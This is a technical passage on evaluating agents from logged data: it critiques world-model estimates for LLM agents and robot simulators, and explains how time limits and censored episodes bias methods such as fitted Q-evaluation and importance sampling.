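The derivation behind the steering multiplies the probability of each logged episode by the target policy's action probabilities but fails to divide by the behaviour policy's. Liu and colleagues state that with a perfect model of the log, this gives exactly the episodes that the target policy would produce. In general, that is true only if the behaviour policy chose all actions equally often, as in random-policy data. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the behaviour policy picks A 80% of the time while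 the target policy picks it 20% of the time. The products for A and B are both 0.16, so the formula gives each action half the time.

Liu and colleagues tested ADWM on four benchmarks: HotpotQA (answering questions by searching), ScienceWorld (science tasks in a text world), ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) and WebShop (online shopping). The simulators learned from 256 to 744 episodes each, logged by other agents that succeeded 3.5% to 12.5% of the time. Each of five comparisons used five versions of one agent, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. A sixth comparison pooled the versions of two HotpotQA agents. Liu and colleagues ran every version in the real benchmark for 64 to 128 episodes.

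The table shows the rank correlation between the estimates and the live results.

| Comparison | Policies | ADWM (95% interval) | FQE | Doubly robust | Importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.00) | −0.10 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | 5 | 0.82 (0.00 to 1.00) | −0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 5 | 0.67 (−0.91 to 1.00) | 0.82 | 0.21 | −0.82 | 0.00 |
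| ALFWorld, second agent | 5 | 0.80 (0.11 to 1.00) | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.70 | 0.00 |
| WebShop | 5 | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.00) | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA, two agents | 10 | 0.81 (0.23 to 1.00) | 0.12 | −0.64 | −0.52 | 0.13 |
| Mean | | 0.82 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.61 | 0.48 |

ADWM was the only method with a positive correlation in every comparison. A sixth method, which estimated values without using the target policy's actions, had a correlation of zero in the first five comparisons and −0.45 in the last.

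### Ranking noisy copies of one agent

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Ordering five policies at random would give a rank correlation of 0.9 or more one time in 24. The live order is also uncertain, because some policies differ by only a few successes. For the second ALFWorld agent, the versions with 50%, 75% and 100% random actions succeeded in four, two and none of 72 live episodes.

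More importantly, random actions almost always make an agent worse, so the order of the five versions is easy to guess. Ranking them by their share of random actions, without a log or a simulator, gives correlations of 0.90, 0.97, 0.97, 1.00 and 0.90 with the live results. ADWM did no better than this in any of the five comparisons. The pooled comparison is a better test, because the share of random actions can't rank two agents that have the same share, but much of the difference between its ten policies still comes from random actions.

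Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with FQE. The standard method for such versions lowers the estimate in proportion to the share of random actions. This produced correlations of about 0.9 everywhere, even when the learned values were wrong. To remove this effect from the FQE baseline, they trained a separate value function for each version. They also attribute weighted importance sampling's high correlations to numerical rounding.

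The baselines were at a disadvantage too. An LLM agent doesn't provide a probability for every possible action, so the FQE baseline used the action with the highest learned value instead of the agent's own choice, and therefore evaluated a different policy from the target. The reweighting methods used logs from agents that always gave their most likely response, so the logs lacked the random choices that importance sampling needs. Their weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude and came from token probabilities that only approximated the real action probabilities. The comparison shows that these versions of the baselines fail on such logs, but not how FQE would do with the agent's real choices.

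ADWM's estimates are also far from the live success rates. These are the results for the second ALFWorld agent:

| Random actions | Live success rate | ADWM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 0.792 |
| 25% | 13.9% | 0.789 |
| 50% | 5.6% | 0.789 |
| 75% | 2.8% | 0.767 |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.778 |

The estimates differ so little that chance can easily change their order. Five repeats with different random seeds gave correlations of −0.50, 0.90, 1.00, −0.30 and 0.80. The reported correlation of 0.80 comes from averaging the estimates before ranking them.

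When all their actions are random, the two ALFWorld agents are the same policy. Neither ever succeeded live in that setting, but their simulator estimates were 0.541 and 0.778. These estimates aren't comparable because the two simulators learned from different logs. The random policy's 0.778 is also higher than the 0.554 estimated for the first agent without added noise, which succeeded in 15% of its live episodes.

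One reason may be how ADWM computes its score. The formula in the paper adds up predicted rewards, but the pseudocode uses a bank of successful examples and records the highest value of "cos" in each simulated episode. "Cos" is presumably the cosine similarity between the simulated state and a past success. If so, the estimates are similarity scores, and there is no reason to expect them to match success rates.

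ADWM's simulated episodes also end too early in ALFWorld. Logged episodes averaged over 29 steps out of a maximum of 30, while simulated ones averaged 18 for the first agent and 12 for the second. The second agent succeeded in at most 25% of its live episodes. If its failures ran to the 30-step limit, as nearly all the logged failures did, its live episodes averaged at least 22.5 steps.

How Liu and colleagues trained the termination model probably contributed to this. Endings are rare in the logs, so they gave them up to 50 times the weight of other steps, and they stopped a simulated episode when the model's output reached 0.5. With a weight of 50, a perfectly fitted model outputs 0.5 when the real chance of an ending is only 1 in 51.

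Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the errors of the next-state, reward and termination models on held-out data and the accuracy of the final estimates. In WebShop, when the adapter's output had to be matched to one of eight observations, the match was right about 10% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The agent probably couldn't tell which page it was on, but the rank correlation was still 0.90.

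### Robot simulators and imagined successes

Learned robot simulators usually generate camera images, and their errors often occur when the robot touches something. Successful demonstrations contain few examples of a gripper closing on nothing, so a simulator trained on them may show the robot lifting an object that it narrowly missed.

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, call this "hallucinated success" and found that it was the most common error in simulators trained on data from human operators. They instead collected data by letting the robot play without supervision for up to eight hours. One model proposes tasks based on what is on the table, and a general-purpose policy attempts them. The resulting data contain many missed grasps, slips and collisions.

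Training the simulator on six hours of robot play instead of six hours of demonstrations reduced a standard measure of image error from 0.080 to 0.066 for missed grasps, but only from 0.084 to 0.082 for successes. Variety alone wasn't enough, since a simulator trained on human operators playing freely with the objects gave the worst estimates of policy performance. This may be because people move the robot differently from the policies, so their data covers the policies' movements poorly.

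Yin and colleagues then ran each of 18 policies for 50 episodes in the simulator trained on robot play and 20 times on a real robot. The simulated and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.877, where 1 would mean an exact straight-line relationship. With only 20 runs per policy, each real success rate has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would not have had a correlation of 1.

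Imagined successes are especially misleading if the policy was trained in the same simulator. When Yin and colleagues trained a policy in the simulator based on demonstrations, it learned to exploit the simulator's errors, and its success rate on the real robot fell. A test in that simulator would probably not have revealed the decline.

Simulators can also be too pessimistic. *ViTacWorld* (Huang, Sang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simulator that predicts touch-sensor readings as well as camera images, and adjusted it using 50 live runs per task. The researchers then tested three successive versions of a policy on four tasks, including plugging in a charger and peeling a cucumber. They ran each version 50 times per task on a real robot and 50 times in the simulator, from the same starting positions, and a person judged all the outcomes by the same criteria.

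The correlation over the 12 combinations was 0.863, and the simulator ranked the three versions correctly on every task. But it underestimated the success rate by 9 percentage points on average, and its mean absolute error was 12.3 points. The latest version of the policy succeeded in 86% of the real cucumber trials but only 60% of the simulated ones. That 26-point gap is about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

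### Replaying recorded actions

The highest correlation comes from a different kind of test. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluated six robot policies with a simulator called HF-WM, using 90 real-robot sessions per policy. They taught the simulator about failures by altering the actions in successful demonstrations and rewarding it for videos that followed the altered actions and looked physically plausible. GPT-5 watched the simulated videos and judged whether each attempt succeeded. The simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and an average error of 2.4 points.

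However, the simulator received the first camera image and the policy's whole action sequence for each session. The actions appear to have been recorded in live runs and replayed, in which case the policy never reacted to the simulated images. Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* that they replayed recorded actions. They tested two policies on five tasks. Their simulator tended to underestimate success before they adjusted it with 50 live runs per task. After the adjustment, the correlation was 0.870.

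Replay can't substitute for live testing, because someone has to run the policy live to record the actions, and by then the result is known. It is also an easier test in some ways, because the recorded actions reflect what really happened and can reveal the outcome. If a robot reaches for the same object twice, the first attempt probably failed. In the maze, the number of moves alone can reveal success, since an episode with fewer than 1,000 moves must have ended at the exit. Replay also can't show whether a small error in a simulated image would lead the policy to choose a different action. It does test whether the simulator predicts the consequences of given actions, which is necessary but not sufficient for a good estimate.

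All four robot studies compared their simulators with real robots rather than with another simulator.

| Study | Source of the actions | Real runs | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Policy acting in the simulator | 20 for each of 18 policies | 0.877 |
| Huang and colleagues | Policy acting in the simulator | 50 for each of 12 combinations of policy and task | 0.863 |
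| Tu and colleagues | Apparently replayed from live runs | 90 for each of six policies | 0.983 |
| Jain and colleagues | Replayed from live runs | 20 per task for two policies on five tasks | 0.870 |

### High correlations with wrong success rates

A Pearson correlation, like a rank correlation, can be perfect even if every estimate is wrong. For example, if a simulator halves every success rate, the correlation is still 1. No standard correction would fix such errors, since ADWM's estimates were too high and those of Huang and colleagues were mostly too low.

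The correlation also depends on how widely the policies' true success rates vary. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated to the true success rates. The correlation would typically be about 0.94 for policies that succeed 10%, 35%, 60% and 85% of the time, but about 0.41 for the four maze policies, which succeed 30%, 34%, 38% and 42% of the time. In Huang and colleagues' test, real success rates ranged from 20% to 94%, partly because some tasks were harder than others. Their correlation of 0.863 is therefore a poor guide to how well the simulator could distinguish two similar policies on one task.

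## What should a timed-out episode count as?

The maze agent runs out of time in 70% of its episodes, and how to count them depends on what the estimate is for. If it is for the success rate within the time limit, they count as failures and the rate is 30%. The success rate without a limit may be higher. If a third of the timed-out episodes would eventually reach the exit, it is 0.30 + 0.70/3, or 53%. Dropping the timed-out episodes leaves only successes and gives 100%, which measures neither success rate.

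Even if the maze agent itself produced the log, the logged outcomes determine only its success rate within the time limit. Its success rate without a limit could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the timed-out episodes would ever have succeeded, to 100%, if all of them only needed more time.

The right choice depends on why the limit exists. If users will stop the agent after 1,000 steps because they pay for each one, they need the limited rate. If the tester set the limit only to get through more episodes, the unlimited rate is probably more useful. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the car would have crashed just after the finish line, that doesn't matter when the task really ends there, but it matters a lot when the line is only where the tester stopped watching.

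A policy can do well within the time limit but badly if the episode continues. In a toy problem from *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018), an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and every later step in the trap gives a reward of −1. The best policy within the limit is to jump on the last step, for a return of 1. If the episode ran for ten more steps, the same policy's return would be −9.

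Pardo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot. When the robot could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before its 300-step episode ended, which gained some distance but would have led to a fall. When they instead trained it to perform well indefinitely, using episodes of only 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

### Two flags for the end of an episode

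An analyst can't choose between the two quantities if the log doesn't show which episodes timed out. Gymnasium, a widely used open-source interface for reinforcement-learning environments, therefore returns two flags after every step. "Terminated" means the task itself ended, by success or failure. "Truncated" means something outside the task, usually a time limit, stopped the episode. Both can be true, as when the maze agent reaches the exit on step 1,000. The episode then counts as terminated, since no further reward was available.

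Older versions of the interface returned a single flag, "done", and kept the reason for the ending in a separate field that many programmers overlooked. In *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, reports that only one of the top four search results for tutorials on a popular learning algorithm in July 2022 handled time limits correctly. The maintainers decided against a fix that was more compatible with old code because that code would have kept running with the same mistake.

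Logged datasets need both flags too. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026) describes a library of 338 datasets that stores the two flags separately for every episode, along with the settings of the original environment. As Younis and colleagues point out, changing the time limit is enough to make scores incomparable, and a bare list of transitions doesn't show the change.

The termination and truncation flags don't determine which quantity to estimate. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* treats reaching the limit as termination if the limit is part of the task, and says the agent's observations must then include the remaining time. Reaching the same 1,000-step limit can therefore count as termination in one study and truncation in another.

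### Two regression targets

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) learns values by repeated regression, and the two quantities require different targets at the limit. Pardo and colleagues give both for state values. In the notation used for FQE, the target for performance within the limit, with h steps remaining before the action, is

y = r, if the episode ended for any reason

y = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′, h − 1), otherwise

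The remaining time is part of the state here because it affects the value. A maze agent 50 steps from the exit will probably reach it with 500 steps left but can't with only 20.

For performance without a limit, the target is

y = r, if the task itself ended

y = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′), otherwise, including at time-outs

The learner therefore adds the estimated value of the last state, as though the episode had continued. In the maze example, that value would average one third over the timed-out episodes, raising the figure from 30% to 53%.

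The second target is the usual one for training agents. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it standard off-policy practice. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found that it significantly improved training in simulated walking tasks, especially for the robots that reached the time limit most often. However, an estimate based on this target measures a different quantity from a live test of 1,000 steps, so a perfect estimate for the maze agent would be 53% while the live result would be 30%.

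The analyst must make the same decision for other estimators. Importance sampling uses the logged return, so it estimates limited performance unless the analyst adds a learned value for the last state, multiplied by γ¹⁰⁰⁰ for a time-out after 1,000 steps. The doubly robust estimator's backward recursion starts from zero for limited performance, but for unlimited performance it should start from the last state's learned value if the episode timed out. In a learned simulator, the analyst can let episodes run past the limit, though the model may not have been trained on any data from beyond it.

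### A worked example with one state

Suppose a task has one state, every step earns a reward of 1, and the tester stops each episode after 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.999, the value without a limit is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000

and the value within the limit is

(1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.999) = 632

Now suppose FQE treats time-outs as terminations and the state doesn't include the remaining time. One transition in every 1,000 has a regression target of 1, and the rest have a target of 1 + 0.999V. The regression can't tell these transitions apart, so it fits their average:

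V = 1 + 0.999 × 0.999 × V

The solution, V = 500, is the correct value for a different task, in which every step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the episode.

| How FQE treats the time-out | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transition, with enough rounds for the value to settle | 1,000 |
| Ordinary transition, stopped after exactly 1,000 rounds | 632 |
| Termination, with the remaining time in the state | 632 |
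| Termination, without the remaining time in the state | 500 |

The last method gives 500 at every point in the episode. The true time-limited value starts at 632, falls to 500 when 693 steps remain, and is 10 when 10 steps remain. Pardo and colleagues observed the same pattern in a simulated balancing task that also had a 1,000-step limit. An agent that could see the remaining time learned that its expected return shrank as the limit approached, while an agent without that information learned a constant value.

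A smaller discount factor brings the two correct answers closer together but doesn't fix the mistake of treating time-outs as terminations and ignoring the remaining time. According to *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025), a limit of H steps reduces the value by at most γᴴ times the largest possible value. With γ = 0.999, this bound is 0.368 × 1,000 = 368, which equals the gap in the example. With γ = 0.99, the gap is less than 0.01 and both correct values are almost exactly 100, but the mistake would still give 91.

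This mistake does no harm to the overall estimate in one case, when γ = 1, the log comes from the target policy itself, and FQE uses a table. In a large log, the estimate for the starting states is then the average logged return, which is the correct time-limited value, however many states there are. A check on the logging policy's own data would therefore give the right answer, which makes the mistake easy to miss.

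### Time-outs inherited from another policy

This agreement fails with off-policy data because the logged time-outs depend on how the behaviour policy moved. Pardo and colleagues note that the termination probability in the first state would be 1/T, where T is the time limit, for an agent that stays there for the whole episode, and zero for an agent that always leaves immediately.

Suppose the behaviour policy in the 200-square corridor instead steps forward 20% of the time and otherwise waits. It needs 1,000 steps on average to reach the exit, so about half its episodes time out. The target policy always steps forward and reaches the exit in 200 steps, so its success rate is 100% with or without the limit. But some logged episodes time out on a forward step, so FQE would treat stepping forward as having a small chance of ending the episode in failure. With γ = 1 and a large log, it would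 estimate the target's success rate at about 88%.

Adding the remaining time to the state removes this bias but can ruin coverage. The target policy reaches square 100 with 900 steps remaining. The behaviour policy would have to step forward 100 times in a row to get there that early, so a table with a separate entry for each combination of square and remaining time would have no data for this entry.

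The maze itself works the same way at step 5 as at step 905, so each logged transition can serve for every remaining time. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a separate value function for each number of remaining steps and learns each one from the function for one step fewer:

Q_h(s, a) = E[r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q_{h−1}(s′, a′)], with Q₀ = 0

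FQE already accounts for the time limit if its value estimates start at zero and it stops after 1,000 rounds. The analyst can treat every time-out as an ordinary transition because the number of rounds limits the episode length. In the corridor, this gives the correct 100%, because the log contains forward steps from every square.

The shortcut fails if the environment depends on the time step, for example if a door locks after 500 steps. The state then has to include the time. If only the target agent's choices depend on the time, the analyst can still reuse the transitions but needs the agent's choice for every combination of state and remaining time. For 400 squares and 1,000 steps, that is 400,000 decisions, slightly more than in the nine-day live test.

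All of this requires the log to contain the state reached at the time limit. If that state is missing, the analyst can drop the final transition and keep the rest of the episode. The analyst then has to drop the same step from every episode that lasted that long, including those that succeeded on it, because otherwise the step would appear in the data only when it led to success.

### Correcting timed-out robot episodes

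Robots often keep trying until someone stops them, so a time-out may interrupt an attempt that was about to work. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct the values of such episodes by using values from successful ones.

They studied three tasks. In simulation, one policy put a bowl on a plate and another placed a square nut on a peg. On a real robot, a human operator folded a towel by remote control. The training data consisted of 200 episodes for each simulated task and 150 for the towel, and exactly half of each set had timed out. That split was evidently deliberate, so it can't be used to estimate how often the policies succeed.

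The study is offline because it used only recorded episodes. It is not off-policy, because those episodes came from the policy under evaluation or, in the towel task, from the operator. The method does not correct for differences between two policies, so it evaluates whichever policy produced the episodes.

"Liveness" is a term from control theory for whether a system ever reaches a desired set of states. The value runs from −1 at the goal to 1 for a state that never leads there, so lower is better. Let l(s) be −1 in a goal state and 1 elsewhere. The update for each logged step from s to s′ is

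V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ · min{l(s), V(s′)}

A state k steps before the goal then has a value of 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.993, the setting for the simulated tasks, the value is about 0 when the goal is 100 steps away and 0.65 when it is 250 steps away. Every state in a timed-out episode has a value of 1, as if the goal were infinitely far away.

The correction has two stages:

1. Learn values from the successful episodes alone.
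2. Replace l(s) with these values for states that resemble ones in the successful episodes, keep it at 1 for other states, and learn again from all the episodes.

Suppose a robot grasps the bowl, drops it and then runs out of time. If successful robots were typically 100 steps from the goal after a similar grasp, the grasp in the timed-out episode gets a value close to 0 instead of 1. The values of earlier states in that episode improve too, because the update carries values backwards. The states after the drop keep a value of 1 unless they also resemble states in a successful episode.

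Wang and colleagues converted the values into estimated numbers of steps to the goal and scored them on held-out episodes. For a stretch of a successful episode that reached the goal in N steps, they counted a frame as correct if the estimate was below N. For a timed-out episode, they counted a frame as correct if the estimate was above a standard duration for the task (200 steps for the bowl and 100 for the other two tasks). The table compares the full method with a version that skipped the correction.

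| Task | Successful frames correct, without correction | With correction | Timed-out frames correct, without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on plate | 84.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 92.4% |
| Nut on peg | 62.8% | 72.8% | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Towel folding | 30.4% | 64.3% | 97.1% | 92.3% |

The correction made the method much better at recognising states from which the task could still succeed, and slightly worse at recognising failures. The gain was smallest in the nut task, probably because the policy never recovered after dropping the nut, so its time-outs were failures. Learning from the logged returns of whole episodes showed the opposite pattern. In the bowl task, it classified 99.9% of frames from timed-out episodes correctly, but only 70% of frames from successful ones.

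Some of the apparent loss on failures may not be an error. The bowl episodes timed out after 250 steps, so only frames at step 50 or earlier are followed by the full 200 steps of recording needed to show that the robot did not succeed in that time. About four fifths of the timed-out frames in that task come later and have no known right answer, but the scoring treats them all as failures. Letting some of the timed-out robots continue would have shown which of them could recover.

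The corrected values also don't measure a success rate, with or without a limit. The second stage takes the lower of two values, so a timed-out episode can't cancel the optimism from a successful one. Every maze episode starts in the same square, and successful ones take 200 steps, so an exact table would put that square about 200 steps from the exit whether the agent got out 30% or 90% of the time. The values may still be useful for following a robot's progress within an episode.

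In practice, a neural network implicitly determines which states are treated as alike, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the values too optimistic. They also have no systematic way to tell whether a given dataset will skew the values up or down.

### When the added value is a guess

Adding an estimated value at the time limit works only if the log includes what happened after states like the last one. It often does in a maze with a memoryless agent, because other episodes that passed through the same square earlier in their runs and continued provide data for estimating that square's value.

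If the state in the one-state example also includes a step counter, every time-out leads to a state with the counter at 1,000, and no logged transition starts from there. FQE uses that state's value in its regression targets but has no data to correct it. If the values are stored in a table that starts at zero, that state's value stays at zero, and the estimate is 632, even though it is meant to have no time limit. If a neural network extrapolates to 2,000 instead, the estimate is 632 + 0.368 × 2,000, or 1,368. The regression may fit the log perfectly in both cases.

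A step counter is easy to remove, but many agents have states that grow or change steadily over an episode. The maze agent's map fills up, and a language agent's history gets longer with every action. If every episode stops at 1,000 steps, the logs contain nothing that happens after a history of that length, so the estimated value at the limit depends entirely on how the learned function generalises from shorter histories.

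In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied a similar gap in agents trained on short simulated episodes. Some states could be reached only on the last simulated step, so their values were used as targets but never updated. When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned simulator with the true environment, the agents still failed on most tasks, and their estimated values grew enormously. In a small test problem with 10-step episodes in place of the full 30, correcting the values of only these states was enough to solve the problem.

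Training makes errors in value estimates worse because the agent learns to prefer actions it overrates. These errors do less damage in evaluation, where the target policy is fixed. If an episode times out after T steps, an error of e in the value estimated at that point changes the estimate for the start of the episode by γᵀe. That is 37% of the error when T = 1,000 and γ = 0.999, and all of it when γ = 1.

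With γ = 1, FQE can give a looping state the wrong value even where the log contains continuations. Suppose a timed-out agent is pushing against a wall and would do so forever. Its next state is the same as its current one and the reward is 0, so the regression target for the state is the state's own value, and any number satisfies the equation. FQE that starts from zero correctly returns 0, but a network that starts at 0.5 may stay there, which would count an episode that could never succeed as half a success. With γ slightly below 1, only 0 satisfies the equation, but a wrong value shrinks slowly, taking about 700 rounds to halve at γ = 0.999.

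The surest remedy is to record what happens after the limit. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, ran episodes past the usual limit when they collected returns for training a value function. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, the number of extra steps that keeps the missing rewards below a tolerance τ is

ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ

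The guarantee covers every state before the original limit. For the one-state task with γ = 0.999 and a tolerance of 10, or 1% of the unlimited value, it requires about 4,600 extra steps, which would lengthen each episode from 1,000 steps to 5,600. Across the 15 simulated robot tasks that Kernbach and colleagues tested, longer episodes reduced the total number of training steps, including the extra ones, by 10.4%. The formula gives no guarantee for the maze with γ = 1, because reaching the exit is worth the same however late it happens.

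## How do time-outs and unequal episode lengths distort the logs?

A maze episode cut off at 1,000 steps shows only that the agent needs more than 1,000 steps to get out, if it ever would. Statisticians call this censoring. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a study early, and they have developed corrections for it. These corrections work when episodes are cut off at different times, but not when every episode is cut off at the same limit.

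### Correcting for records that stop early

In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*, Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026) adapted one of these corrections to off-policy evaluation. They consider a single decision, such as which offer to send a customer, followed by a wait for some event. L is the time until the event, and C is the time when observation stops. The log contains the earlier time, T = min(L, C), and a flag for whether the event happened. They want to estimate the probability that the event takes longer than some time t, or the average wait up to a fixed horizon.

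The naive estimate weights each record by w, the ratio of action probabilities, and ignores the flag:

V̂(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · 1{Tᵢ > t}

where 1{Tᵢ > t} is 1 if the record is longer than t and 0 otherwise. But a record is longer than t only if both L and C are. Let S(t) be the probability that the event takes longer than t, and G(t) the probability that observation lasts longer than t. If L and C are independent for a given situation and action, the estimate centres on the average of S(t) · G(t) instead of S(t). It is therefore too low even when observation stops purely at random, and more data doesn't help.

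Suppose the maze agent gets out within 500 steps in 27% of runs, so S(500) is 0.73, and random power cuts would stop 20% of runs before step 500. Then only 0.73 × 0.8 = 58.4% of the records are longer than 500 steps. An analyst who mistakes every ending for an exit would conclude that the agent got out within 500 steps in 41.6% of runs.

The correction divides by the probability of still being under observation:

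V̂(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · 1{Tᵢ > t} / G(t)

Each run still under observation at step 500 now counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 runs, which brings the estimate back to 73%. The analyst usually has to estimate G (0.8 here) from the log, and small values of G make the result noisy. With identical policies and identical starting situations, the variance per record is S/G − S², where S is 0.73 here. This is nearly double what it would be without power cuts, and if G were 0.1 it would be 34 times as high.

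Kubota and colleagues also give a doubly robust version, which adds a model of the waiting times. It is unbiased if the model of when observation stops is correct and either the waiting-time model or the logged action probabilities are also correct.

They tested the estimators on customer records from the Starbucks app. The event was a customer's first purchase after one of ten offers. Real records can't show how a customer would have responded to a different offer, so they fitted a model to 60% of the records and treated its predictions as the truth. They then cut observation short at random times that depended on the customer's income and age. The table shows the errors in the estimated average wait over the first 120 hours, converted from squared hours to hours.

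| Estimator | Bias | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Model of waiting times only, ignoring censoring | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Importance sampling, ignoring censoring | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Doubly robust, ignoring censoring | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| Importance sampling, corrected | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Doubly robust, corrected | 2.1 | 3.3 |

However, the data preparation may contain an error. The paper's formula counts an offer that expired without a purchase as a purchase at the time it expired, unless the artificial cut-off came first. This should matter little for offers valid for at least 120 hours, but it would make customers with shorter offers appear to buy sooner than they did. In fully simulated data, the bias of the uncorrected importance sampling and doubly robust estimates did not shrink as the log grew from 500 to 10,000 records, while the error of the corrected estimates fell steadily.

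### When the reason for stopping is missing from the log

Random stopping does less harm to methods that learn from single steps, such as fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, study a relative of FQE that uses only the recorded steps. They prove that its estimate approaches the true value as the log grows if dropout depends only on what was already recorded. In that case, the remaining steps still show what tends to follow each state and action.

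Dropout biases the log if it depends on the next state or reward and prevents that step from being recorded. Suppose a certain move leads to a good or a bad corridor with equal probability. When the agent enters the bad corridor, an operator stops the run half the time, before the log records the step. The log then contains two good outcomes for every bad one, so the move appears to lead to the good corridor 67% of the time. Counting each recorded bad outcome twice would restore the correct 50%.

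Analysts can't easily find out that the right factor is two, because the log doesn't contain the missing outcomes. Wang and colleagues use a "shadow variable", a recorded quantity that helps predict the next outcome but is unrelated to dropout once that outcome is known. Analysts have to justify the choice from their knowledge of the task, since they can't tell from the log whether dropout depends on missing information.

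In a simulation with 500 subjects and 10 steps, where higher rewards made dropout more likely, the uncorrected estimate had a bias of −0.60 and the corrected one had a bias of −0.02. The uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 subjects but 82% of the time with 1,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

The evidence from patients is weaker. In hospital records of sepsis patients, about 72% of whom had incomplete trajectories, the correction raised the estimates by at most about 0.1, while the estimates' standard errors were 0.3 to 0.6. Wang and colleagues then used their own rule to remove data from 4,490 complete trajectories. The estimate for the doctors' policy fell from 1.08 to 0.50, and the correction brought it back to 0.99. But the rule used the same measurements as their dropout model, and the corrected estimate had a standard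 error of 0.50.

### A limit that every episode shares

Both corrections use episodes that continued as substitutes for similar ones that stopped. If every maze episode stops by step 1,000, there are no substitutes after that step. G(t) is 0 beyond the limit, so Kubota and colleagues' formula would divide zero by zero. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the next step always has some minimum probability of entering the log, which is false at the limit.

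Their estimator can still produce a value for an endless task, but this is because it assumes that the environment behaves the same way at every step, not because of the weights. FQE makes the same assumption when it treats time-outs as ordinary transitions.

Many short episodes can replace a few long ones under certain assumptions. In *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) assume that the value function is a sum of separate effects of a few state variables. They prove that the estimate is accurate if either the number of episodes or their length is large enough. The short episodes would still have to include the states the agent reaches late in a long run.

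A log with several time limits contains more information than one in which every limit is short. Suppose 500 maze runs had a limit of 500 steps and another 500 had a limit of 1,000, and the choice of limit had nothing to do with how a run was going. In 270 of the 1,000 runs, the agent exits within the first 500 steps, and in 15 of the runs with the longer limit, it exits later. Pooling all the runs gives a success rate of 28.5%, which is wrong for both limits.

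*Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Metelli and Restelli, 2023) gives an unbiased estimator for episodes of different planned lengths. It divides the total reward at each step by the number of episodes that cover that step. In the maze, all 1,000 runs cover the first 500 steps but only 500 cover steps 501 to 1,000, so the estimated success rate within 1,000 steps is 270/1,000 + 15/500 = 30%. A run that reaches the exit early still counts as covering the remaining steps of its planned length, with rewards of 0.

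### Changing the limit after logging

An analyst can use episodes logged under a long time limit to estimate performance under a shorter one. If the logged limit is 1,000 steps and the new limit is 500, the analyst cuts every episode at step 500 and counts those that haven't reached the exit as time-outs. Each importance-sampling weight is then a product of at most 500 ratios, which lowers the variance. If the target agent can see how much time remains, the ratios must use its action probabilities under the shorter limit.

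Logs from episodes capped at 500 steps can't establish the success rate under a longer limit. If 27% of episodes succeed within 500 steps, the log looks the same whether the other 73% would get out at step 501 or never. Extrapolating from the recorded exit times assumes that the agents still inside resemble those that have left, which is wrong if many of the remaining agents are pushing against a wall.

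It is therefore better to set the limit for logging at the longest one that anybody is likely to ask about.

### Limits on clock time

A limit on clock time gives faster agents more steps. In an hour, an agent that needs one second per step can take 3,600 steps, while one that needs four seconds can take only 900. If the fast agent reaches the exit after 1,200 steps, its log records a success after 20 minutes. The slow agent would need 80 minutes to make the same moves, so its episode would end in a time-out.

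The slow agent's time-outs are therefore missing from the fast agent's log, and the analyst has to compute them from the slow agent's decision time. For importance sampling, the analyst cuts every episode at step 900 and counts it as a success only if the agent had reached the exit by then. For FQE with values that start at zero, the analyst stops after 900 rounds. Using the logged outcomes unchanged would count successes that the slow agent has no time to achieve.

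A log from the slow agent can't be used in this way for the fast one, because it contains nothing after step 900.

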